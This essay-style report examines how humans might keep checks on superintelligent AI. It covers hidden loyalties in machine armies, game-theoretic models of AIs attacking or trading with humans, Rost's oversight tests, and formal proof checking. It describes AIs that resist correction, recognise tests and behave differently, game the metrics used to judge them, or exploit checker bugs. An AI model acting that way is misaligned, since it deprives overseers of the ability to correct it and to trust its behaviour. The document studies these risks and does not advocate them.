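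Buying an army's machines from more suppliers does not automatically make a coup less likely. Suppose three companies each supply a third of the army, and each company's machines have an independent 10 percent chance of a hidden loyalty. If a coup needs the whole army, all three loyalties must serve the same plot, and the chance of that is at most one in a thousand. If a third of the army is enough, the chance that at least one third is compromised is 27 percent, almost three times the risk with a single supplier. Using several suppliers helps only if the loyal machines would fight the disloyal ones, or if no part of the army is strong enough to act alone.

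The suppliers may not be independent either. Kolt expects most legal AI agents to run on a handful of underlying models, because the best models are so much better than the rest. An agent that drafted a law and another that judged cases under it might then share the same biases and mistakes, and Madison's separate offices would behave more like one office.

AI could also strengthen the branches that oversee the executive. *Liberty by Design* argues that a legislature and courts staffed only by people could not keep up with an executive run by superintelligence, and that both should use AI to extend their oversight while humans stay in charge. A committee that can now read only a small sample of an agency's decisions could have AI check all of them. Forethought recommends giving legislators from every major party access to information about the most advanced systems, and letting outside auditors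 inspect how developers trained them. People might not be able to judge the auditors' findings, and an auditor with weaker AI than the executive would have little chance of finding a well-hidden loyalty in those systems.

Oversight by AI becomes circular if the same systems also make the rules. Kolt's example is the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude. It lists several Claude models as contributors, and they wrote the first draft of some passages. Anthropic invited this help, and its staff remained responsible for the document. But a more capable agent helping to write binding laws could make them lenient towards itself.

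Machines could also enforce the law too thoroughly. Police have never had the time to pursue every minor offence, and Kolt argues that this leaves room for civil disobedience and for challenges to unjust laws. *Liberty by Design* adds that employees sometimes refuse unethical tasks or tell the public about them. A government that automated its offices would lose these informal checks unless it replaced them, for instance by having AI systems report illegal orders to a court. It would also have to choose how much lawbreaking to leave unpunished.

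Madison's two stated conditions could still hold if machines replaced soldiers and lower officials. Presidents, legislators and judges could still be ambitious people in separate offices, with reason to guard their powers against one another. But orders from the legislature and the courts would restrain a president only if the machines answered to those bodies as well as to him.

Somebody would have to give machine soldiers and officials the power to refuse orders before a leader who preferred obedient machines took office, and then protect that power. An engineer could change the rules of half a million machines with one software update, far faster than anyone could change the minds of as many human soldiers. The power to approve updates would therefore need dividing as carefully as the power to go to war. If the president, the legislature and a court all had to consent to an update, none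 of them could use one to turn the army against the others, but they might take weeks to approve a repair for a fault that an enemy was already exploiting.

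## Agreements between parties of very unequal power

Dividing control of an army works only while each body sharing it can stop the others. If one party became stronger than all the others combined, the others would have to rely on its promises. Governments have often made promises to peoples who could not enforce them, so there is some evidence about when the stronger side keeps its word.

### Gentleness without justice

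The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that a large enough difference in strength would make justice irrelevant. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines creatures living among people who can reason but are so weak, in body and mind, that they can never resist or make anyone feel their anger. Common humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people, and the creatures could have no rights or property. Hume writes that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". In his theory, rules about property and promises oblige people because everyone benefits from a society that keeps them. A party that can take whatever it wants without suffering for it gets no such benefit. Hart's condition of approximate equality has the same basis.

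Hume thinks this is plainly how people stand towards animals, and he adds two human examples. Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted them to see the Indians as creatures of this kind, and they abandoned the restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in dealing with them. The gentleness that should have remained without justice therefore failed too. In many countries men have also kept women from owning property, and together they are strong enough to continue. But Hume thinks women can usually break up the men's alliance and gain a share of the rights, so divisions among the strong can protect the weak.

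In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac calls Hume's passage about the weak species controversial. Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people normally think justice matters most where power is very unequal. He contrasted justice as mutual advantage, which gives people only what they could bargain for, with justice as impartiality, which requires terms that everyone affected could reasonably accept. Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that theories based on mutual advantage leave out animals and people with severe disabilities, who may have little to offer in return. She would guarantee them the basic conditions of a dignified life, even if no one else gained.

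If Barry and Nussbaum are right, a superintelligence would owe people justice however weak they were. But this duty would influence its behaviour only if it cared about what it owed. Hume's theory could be wrong about the duties of the strong and still predict how a party that cared only about itself would behave.

### When keeping a promise pays

Game theory makes that prediction more precise. Suppose two parties deal with each other repeatedly, and each gets *R* in every round in which both keep their agreement. A party that betrays the other gets *T* in that round, but the two are in conflict ever after, and it then gets only *P* a round. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth *R*/(1−*d*), and betraying it now is worth *T* + *dP*/(1−*d*). Keeping it is at least as good when

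*d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).*

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the threshold is 0.5, so even a fairly impatient party keeps its word. If conflict barely harms the stronger side, so that its *P* is 2.9, its threshold rises to 0.95. If *P* is greater than *R*, the threshold is above 1, and no amount of patience is enough. Conflict would hurt the weaker side much more. If its *P* is 0, its threshold is only 0.4, so the stronger side's promise is less reliable than the weaker side's.

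The weight *d* also reflects how likely the two parties are to keep dealing with each other. A perfectly patient party that saw a one-in-ten chance each year of no longer needing its partner would have a *d* of 0.9, which is too low when *P* is 2.9. Faster thinking could lower *d* much further. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person, and discounted rewards by 1 percent for each year it experienced, would value a reward one calendar year away at less than a twenty-thousandth of the same reward now.

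### The Cherokee and the Māori

The young United States made treaties with its Indian neighbours partly because war was expensive. In 1789 Henry Knox, the secretary of war, told President Washington that good relations with the Indian nations would cost about $15,000 a year, while a six-month campaign against those on the Wabash River would cost $200,000. Two years later, in the Treaty of Holston, the United States guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not given up.

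By 1830 the population of the United States had more than tripled, and the Cherokee could no longer hope for help from Britain or Spain. They had adopted a written constitution and published a newspaper, and many of them were prosperous farmers, but none of this made the treaties harder to break. Georgia wanted their land for its own citizens, especially after prospectors found gold there. The state declared that its laws applied in Cherokee territory and barred Indians from testifying against white people in most cases.

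A Georgia court sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary, to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the Cherokee nation was a distinct community where Georgia's laws had no force. He added that a weaker power does not surrender its right to govern itself by accepting a stronger one's protection.

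Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the following January and distributed Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee to move west, told a friend that the decision was stillborn because the Court could not make Georgia obey. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up all the nation's land in the East. The Senate approved it with one vote more than it needed. Soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokee in 1838, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died in the camps or on the journey west.

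In terms of the game, *P* had risen above *R* for Georgia. It could win a conflict easily and would then have the land, which was worth more to it than anything the Cherokee could sell. The federal government had made the promise, but Georgia would get most of the benefit from breaking it. The Cherokee did have allies among the strong, as Hume's account of women would suggest, and the House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830 by only 102 votes to 97.

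The Treaty of Waitangi also failed at first but later regained some of its force. British officials and Māori chiefs began signing it in February 1840, when perhaps 80,000 Māori and about 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand. By the end of the 1850s there were as many settlers as Māori. The colonial government fought several Māori tribes in the 1860s and confiscated more than a million hectares of land. In 1877 Chief Justice James Prendergast called the treaty "a simple nullity".

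A century later Māori were roughly a tenth of the population and could not have won a war. Yet in October 1975 Parliament created a tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty, as protesters completed a march down the North Island against the loss of Māori land. Ten years later Parliament let the tribunal hear claims going back to 1840. A 1986 law let the government transfer assets to state-owned companies, but only in ways consistent with the treaty's principles. The next year the Court of Appeal relied on that condition to halt transfers of land that Māori might claim. Governments have since apologised to many tribes and paid compensation, usually a small fraction of what the tribes lost.

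Fear of conflict does not explain this change. Māori had held seats in Parliament since 1867, many had married into settler families, and a growing number of other New Zealanders thought the old breaches were wrong. The court could help because Parliament had written the treaty's principles into a statute and because the government, unlike Georgia, obeyed its judges. Māori still depend on Parliament's consent. In April 2025, after large protests, Parliament voted 112 to 11 against a bill to redefine the treaty's principles, but a later parliament could decide differently.

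Barry and Nussbaum could point to New Zealand as evidence that a stronger side can come to accept duties it could safely ignore. But this change took about a century from Prendergast's judgment, and Māori had to survive as a people, remember the treaty and persuade others. Humans could not do the same if a superintelligence wiped them out or locked in its values so that no argument could change them.

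### Giving machines something to lose

Salib and Goldstein, who also defend liberal democracy for the far future, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that people should give certain AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that both people and machines have a reason to keep the peace. They defend these rights as protection for people, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. It concerns systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan strategically, and might either win or lose a fight against humanity.

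Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner can delete or retrain it when a more useful one is available, and the police and courts would take the owner's side. A system that wanted to achieve its own goals would therefore have a reason to strike first, and people who realised this would have a reason to shut it down sooner. Threatening it with punishment would not help, because it would already expect the worst. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with illustrative payoffs, the AIs' first and the humans' second:

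| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each. These are the payoffs from the earlier example multiplied by a thousand, but here even patient parties cannot sustain cooperation, because a successful attack destroys or permanently disables the other side, which can then never retaliate.

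A law that only forbade people to delete AIs would be a fragile solution. In the model, people could still exploit AIs but would have to treat them somewhat better, which might give AIs 1,500 for obeying and humans 3,500. AIs would then prefer obeying to fighting, which gives them 1,000, and humans would prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone, which gives humans 3,000. This works only if humans can give up more than 1,000 of the 5,000 they would get from a one-sided attack and still keep more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, no division could do both. AIs would also have reason to expect people to withdraw the protection when it became inconvenient.

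Both sides gain from a contract. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the deal. Salib and Goldstein assume that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns, and it needs the right to sue so that people cannot dictate terms by threatening to damage it. A contract not to fight would not work, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it.

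Peace is still not guaranteed in this game, because if each side expects the other to attack, attacking remains the best reply. Salib and Goldstein hope that passing the law would itself help by showing AIs that people intended to cooperate.

Their total also counts distant gains in full. They say that discounting would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only if the discount is small. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1−*d*), where *d* is the discount factor per exchange. This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, each side could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer peace. With one a month, the limit would be about 0.7 percent a year. The proposal therefore works only if trade is frequent or the gains from each exchange are large compared with what an attacker could seize.

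### When the gains run out

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing to offer AIs. Comparative advantage could make human work useful even to far more capable AIs, but only if the AIs were short of something people do not need. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so it could use every chip for its own goals, but one short of energy would have a reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

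In their view, an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it stopped having reasons to cooperate. It would need to be able to win with almost no risk, and before people could destroy the resources it wanted. They mention a system that would destroy those resources automatically after an AI takeover. This would give the AI less to gain from conflict, but an accident or false alarm could trigger the system.

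Even a lasting peace could become much less favourable to people. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer an agreement that gave them more. If instead the AIs would win 99 times in 100 and war would destroy only 1 percent, the AIs could expect about 98 percent from fighting and humans about 1 percent. No agreement acceptable to the AIs would then give humans more than about 2 percent. In a vastly richer world that might still be a comfortable share, but it would shrink further as the AIs grew stronger.

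Trade could widen the gap in power, since AIs might spend their earnings on weapons or on research into better AI. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous, and would not give them rights to copy or improve themselves freely. People could enforce these conditions only while they remained strong enough. The United States guaranteed Cherokee land when war was expensive, but the Cherokee could not make it keep the guarantee once the country had grown.

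The evidence that trade prevents violence is encouraging, but it comes from human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite a study showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, each group could still hurt the other and could not do everything for itself.

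Treating all humans as one player also hides their different incentives. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI company would keep the benefit of shutting down a troublesome system, while everyone would share the risk of retaliation. Similarly, Georgia gained the land while the federal government broke its word. A government that wanted peace with AIs would have to be able to restrain its own companies, and AIs would have to restrain any AIs that gained more from war.

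### Changing what the strong want

Threats and trade matter less if the stronger side cares about the weaker one. Suppose each side gets 3 a round from cooperation, but the stronger side gets 3.5 from permanent conflict (its *P*) and the weaker side gets nothing after a betrayal. A purely selfish stronger side breaks the agreement. If it values each unit the weaker side receives a third as much as one of its own, cooperation is worth 4 to it, and the threshold falls to 0.67.

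Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, argues that people should build concern for human happiness into superintelligent machines. He attributes the long trend towards human equality, such as the end of slavery in most places and the spread of democracy, to people's roughly equal intelligence and to evolved feelings, such as sympathy and guilt, that support cooperation. Superintelligent machines would end the rough equality in intelligence. Hibbard notes that a person can know about 200 others well, while a machine that knew everyone could predict and manipulate whole economies and governments. But people can choose a machine's motives, so he wants governments to require that such machines value the long-term happiness of all humans and give priority to the least happy.

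Critics told Hibbard that a machine built to produce expressions of happiness might fill the world with smiling dolls. He answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise real human happiness better than people do. It probably would, but that doesn't mean it would pursue human happiness. If its makers had accidentally rewarded it for producing smiles, it could understand their mistake and still make dolls. Hibbard's plan also needs voters to act before the people who control the machines become too powerful to regulate.

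A superintelligence might also have a selfish reason to be kind. Vinge quotes from memory a rule he attributes to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge admired the rule but said most of his friends did not believe it, because its benefit is so hard to explain. Kindness might benefit a superintelligence if it someday met something stronger, such as an older civilisation or its own successor, that judged it by how it had treated the weak. If treating humans decently took 1 percent of its resources and a bad record would make it lose everything, kindness would be worthwhile when the chance of such a meeting was above 1 percent.

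The argument works only if the stronger power rewards kindness, which it does not show. The stronger power might reward cruelty, or not care. A superintelligence that was sure it would never meet a superior would have no selfish reason to follow the rule. People may soon be in the middle position, above animals and below machines, but most have not changed how they treat animals because of it.

### Promises in an ant's vocabulary

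A superintelligence that wanted to keep its promises would still need to know what they meant. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them and asks what instructions the ants should have given. He assumes that the humans obey and tells the story through seven short memoirs by these humans.

In the first case, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, because ants understand bridges and anteaters. When a disease kills whole colonies, the humans can do nothing because they have never studied disease. In the second case, the humans have more freedom, and they breed anteaters on huge farms so that they can release the anteaters beside the colonies and enjoy killing them. The ants had no way to forbid anteater farms, which they could not have imagined.

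Tighter rules cause other problems. Humans who may only give the ants information can tell them where to find food but cannot explain a fungus to them. Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away but may not use an antifungal drug. Another group must leave the anthill exactly as it is, and ends up filling other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting it. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides to send some ants on a spaceship at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer finds none of these arrangements completely satisfactory.

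Conitzer also asks whether the gap between people and AI would be as large as the gap between ants and people. With language and help, people might understand enough to give useful instructions, which is close to Hanson's reply to the goldfish comparison. Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that AI will soon stop improving, but he doubts anyone can be confident that people could understand everything important.

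Treaties already raise a milder form of the problem. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs gave the Crown sovereignty, but in the Māori text, which most of them signed, they gave it *kāwanatanga* (governorship) and kept *tino rangatiratanga* (the full authority of chiefs). In *Worcester*, Marshall doubted that the Cherokee who signed an earlier treaty had distinguished land "allotted" to them from land "marked out" for them. Justice John McLean, concurring, wrote that courts should read such treaties as the Indians had understood them. A superintelligence could apply the same rule to its promises to people. The rule would settle many disputes over words, but it would not help where the weaker side had no concept of the matter, as with the ants and the antifungal drug.

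## Oversight of an authority that its subjects cannot follow

People might ask a superintelligence to govern them if it kept its promises and managed their affairs far better than they could. They would then have to judge a government whose reasons they could not follow. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether the wisest should rule, but they had human rulers in mind.

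### Rule by the wisest

In the *Politics*, Aristotle asks what a city should do with a person whose virtue and political ability far exceed everyone else's. He writes that laws are for equals and that such a person would be like a god among men. He recalls a fable in which hares demand equality and the lions ask where the hares' claws and teeth are. Greek democracies used to banish people who became too powerful, but Aristotle thinks it would be wrong to banish someone of surpassing virtue and that everyone should gladly obey this person as king for life.

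Aristotle's advice is useful only if people can recognise surpassing virtue. Elsewhere in the same book, he argues that ordinary citizens can judge many things they could not make. He says that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and that the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* applies Aristotle's classification of governments, which depends on how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good. A single superintelligence would be a king if its makers had given it the right goals and a tyrant if they had not. A few rival systems would probably form an oligarchy, because competition would push each towards its own interest. Inoue prefers a network of AI systems, people and companies that all need one another. But the subjects of a single superintelligence might not know whether it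 was a king or a tyrant, since a patient tyrant could govern exactly like a good king for years.

The American political theorist Robert Dahl called rule by those who know best "guardianship". In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that no group of people could realistically have the knowledge and virtue it requires. Rost points out that a superintelligence might have the required knowledge, so critics of guardianship would need other arguments.

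The philosopher David Estlund argues that expertise does not give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking and still have no right to lock up his cigarettes.

Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favorable to a superintelligent ruler. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is legitimate if people follow the reasons they already have better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment. A hiker who wants to reach a hut before dark may do best to obey a mountain guide. She does not need to understand the guide's reasoning about the snow, but she does need some evidence that people who follow this guide arrive safely.

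### Six tests and three institutions

Theories like these assume what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and the people they govern. Rost draws six tests from political theory and AI safety research to find out which requirements would fail without it.

| Test | What the authority must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess its reasons and could reasonably accept them |
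| Accountability | It discloses what it does, answers questions and faces penalties |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it, restrict it or shut it down |
| Non-domination | It has no unchecked power to interfere with anyone, whether or not it would use it |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government cannot handle well |
| Resilience | The rest of government can carry on if it fails |

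The test of legitimacy relies mainly on what John Rawls called public reason, the requirement that governments justify their use of power with reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. A minister who closes a hospital can cite its costs and death rates, which citizens can examine and dispute, but not a private revelation. Non-domination comes from Philip Pettit, who holds that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By this standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

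Rost treats all six tests as necessary, so failing one is enough to reject a proposal. Rost accepts that real institutions do not pass them all perfectly, but these institutions still show what passing depends on.

Central banks are fairly accountable. Politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election, so many countries let unelected experts set interest rates. Legislators know less about monetary policy than the experts, but they can read the minutes of the bank's meetings, question its governor and help choose the next one. Each of these checks can make up for weakness in another. If the minutes are vague, a legislator can still see that inflation is 6 percent when the target is 2, and ask why. The checks all work because legislators, with help from economists on their staff, can judge the bank's performance for themselves.

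Rost's example for corrigibility is the Roman dictator, who received almost unlimited command in an emergency but had to give it up within six months and could use it only to preserve the constitution. According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. He was not vastly more capable than other leading Romans, he lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he had refused. Later, armies became more loyal to their generals than to Rome. Sulla, whose army had captured the city, became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC. He eventually resigned, but Julius Caesar accepted the office for life in 44 BC and held it until he was assassinated.

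Rost's example for legitimacy is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required a written warning about the program's limitations and said that its score must not determine the sentence. Disclosure would have solved most of the problem, because people could have understood the method. In one study, COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who knew only a few facts about each defendant. Judges could also disregard the score, because they could assess a defendant without it. A judge advised by a superintelligence might never have a good reason to disagree with it, in which case its advice would determine the sentence.

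Some safeguards are weak even when everyone involved is human. National parliaments in the European Union can object that a draft law deals with something better left to member states. If enough of them object, the European Commission must reconsider the draft, but it can still go ahead. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about the right to strike, which was enough to make the Commission reconsider. It withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments did not support it.

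### A superintelligent body with a limited mandate

Rost then imagines a superintelligence, far more capable than any human institution, that is given one defined job, such as checking whether states are obeying a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the system, and it needs their renewed approval at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job, so any failures come from the gap in ability and not from hostile goals.

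Even so, it fails four of the tests for reasons that Rost considers built into the arrangement. The first is subsidiarity, the rule that higher levels should do only what lower levels cannot do well. The limits on the system's mandate would weaken over time. After it did its first job well, legislatures might lawfully give it a second and a third. In a pandemic or a financial crash it might exceed its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards if it succeeded. It could also show that its subject was connected to others, such as energy or trade, and argue that it needed authority over them too. Subsidiarity would no longer restrict a system that did almost everything better than the lower levels.

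It also fails the test of resilience, because one system doing a vital job is a single point of failure. Rost thinks better design might fix both problems. An independent court could enforce the limits of the mandate, and several systems could replace the single one. The court would be the weaker remedy, because its judges would have to rule on arguments from a party that could out-argue them.

Rost thinks the other two failures, in legitimacy and non-domination, need new political theory. The reasoning of a superintelligence might be incomprehensible even to people who could inspect all of it. COMPAS, by contrast, was opaque because its owner kept it secret, and a 200-page court judgment may be hard to read, but a patient reader can follow it. If people restricted a superintelligence to reasoning that humans could follow, they might lose the advantage they had appointed it for.

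Raz's test by results would then be the best hope, but it would be difficult to apply. The hiker can compare the guide's clients with people who went alone, but if one system managed the world's response to climate change for thirty years, nobody could observe the same thirty years without it. The system could also predict which statistics people would use to judge it and improve those while letting everything else get worse. To choose better statistics, people would have to understand how each one related to what they valued, and possibly only the system would understand that.

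People usually deal with a dominating institution by splitting its powers or replacing its officials. Rost argues that neither remedy applies when the power comes from the gap in ability itself. That seems too strong, because weaker parties sometimes control stronger ones. An unarmed parliament can command an army because many soldiers would refuse to join a coup. The danger is greatest when the stronger party acts as a single unit. If people could keep its power divided, institutional design might still achieve non-domination.

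Rost thinks technical progress might solve the problems with accountability and corrigibility, but it is hard to see how people could correct a system that was able to resist them. The system might want to accept correction, but only if its makers had given it the right goals. Its makers might instead build it so that it could not resist, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. A system too weak to resist would not be the superintelligence Rost is discussing. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the system would accept correction because it needed people's trust to govern well.

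Separate checks would also begin to fail together. Suppose overseers understand a decision well enough to evaluate it with probability *c*. If they do, each of *n* checks independently catches an abuse with probability *q*. If they do not, none of the checks works. The chance of catching the abuse is then

*c × (1 − (1 − q)^n).*

A central bank might have three checks, a *q* of 0.8 and a *c* of 0.95, in which case overseers would catch 94 percent of abuses. If *c* fell to 0.1, they would catch about 10 percent, and adding three more checks would make almost no difference. Legislators could still publish the minutes, hold hearings and keep the power to dismiss, but they would not know when to use that power.

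Rost considers the objection that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to reject such a ruler. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so they do not reject every unelected body. But the verdict on legitimacy still follows almost directly from the assumption that nobody could understand the system. If Hanson is right that people can grasp nearly anything when someone explains it in enough detail, the system is only opaque, and Rost accepts that better tools could then fix the failure of legitimacy.

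### The tests applied to present arrangements

Some of the strain may already be visible. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies the six tests to six arrangements, using evidence up to early 2026. Five deal with AI, and the sixth is the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspection system, which people often propose as a model for AI oversight.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
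|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
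| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The US Food and Drug Administration does best of the five AI arrangements, although it oversees more than 1,250 AI devices, many of them more complex than COMPAS. It can order a recall, and it can approve in advance a range of changes to a device that will keep developing, so only changes outside that range need a new review. The UK institute tests some of the most advanced models but has no power to demand access to them or stop their release. Companies that follow only their own safety policies write the rules, run the tests and interpret the results.

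Rost's main finding is that lack of transparency takes different forms, which need different remedies. A court could force the developer of COMPAS to disclose its method. Disclosure helps less when there are too many devices to review, or when unelected standards bodies turn words like "fairness" into technical specifications. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but tests of an AI model can show only that it has an ability, not that it lacks one. The hardest cases are companies that supervise themselves and models that change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In research that Rost cites, some models recognised tests with up to 80 percent accuracy. An outside examiner could read every file about such a model and still not know how it would behave after release.

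Legitimacy and non-domination are strained or failing in four of the five AI arrangements, and corrigibility is in two. Rost suggests that legitimacy and non-domination suffer more because they depend on understanding, whereas a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system. But resilience, which Rost also expects to depend mostly on good design, is strained or failing in three of the five. Legitimacy and non-domination are already strained for COMPAS, which anyone with statistical training could understand, so these two principles may simply be hard for any unelected body to satisfy.

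The ratings are also the judgment of Rost alone, who devised the tests. Rost rates the companies' corrigibility as strained because they can withdraw their own models, but the test is whether anyone outside can make them do so, and by that standard they fail. More seriously, the most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest rules. Excluding the voluntary commitments, the number of strained or failing ratings is 3, 1, 3 and 4 from the least capable systems to the most, which shows no clear trend. Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis and proposes a way to test it. A very powerful climate model that does not react to its overseers should stay governable through disclosure, while a less capable system that does react should not.

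### Checking an answer without following it

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who wants to write 8,633 as a product of two smaller numbers may have to try 24 primes to find the answer, 89 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication.

Mathematicians recently did this with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof would be far too long for any human to check on paper. Alpöge said that he was presenting it before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according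 to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof was correct. They did not have to understand the argument. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before the proof existed. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland used an Anthropic tool to run the checks, but the result came from the checkers,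 which follow fixed logical rules.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that earlier in the year AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. Programmers responded by writing more checkers, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

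People can therefore oversee some work that they cannot follow. In this case, they had decided in advance, in terms they understood, what would count as success, so they could use a fairly simple procedure to check whether the proof had succeeded. Unlike a proof, however, an AI model can behave well during an inspection and badly afterwards.

### Whether politics has a standard of correctness

Computers can check whether some parts of government meet their standards. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, mentions that researchers in France have used formal methods to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A computer could also check whether a budget adds up or a bill received enough votes. If a superintelligence proposed sites for ambulance stations that put every home within eight minutes' drive, people could check the plan with a map without knowing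 how it had found the sites.

The difficulty is stating the aim correctly, which is hard even in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for non-specialists, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero. An expert would notice this at once, but the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. In October, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

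The dispute over COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, shows that political aims are even harder to state. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. The developer replied that a high score meant much the same risk of reoffending for both groups. They could both be right if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 defendants in one group will reoffend, but only 200 of the 1,000 in another. A program rates 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second as high risk. In each group, 60 percent of the people rated high risk reoffend, and the program identifies 60 percent of the reoffenders. But it wrongly rates as high risk 200 of the 500 people in the first group who will not reoffend (40 percent), and only 80 of the 800 in the second (10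 percent).

Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that if two groups reoffend at different rates, any imperfect risk score that is equally reliable for both must have unequal rates of at least one of two errors, false alarms and missed reoffenders. A computer could verify that a program was fair by one definition and unfair by another, but that would not settle which definition a legislature should write into law.

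Checking may not be enough even where people agree on the aim. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. Mathematicians can at least use the theorem while they look for an explanation. A prisoner has a stronger claim to an explanation, because he needs to know the reasons for his sentence to challenge it, and a certificate that good reasons exist would not help him much.

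Certificates could still satisfy part of Rawls's requirement. If citizens agreed on the premises and a checker confirmed that a decision followed from them, citizens would know that the decision rested on reasons they accepted, even if they could not follow every step. People already treat tax calculations this way. But most political disputes are about the premises, which this kind of check does not settle.

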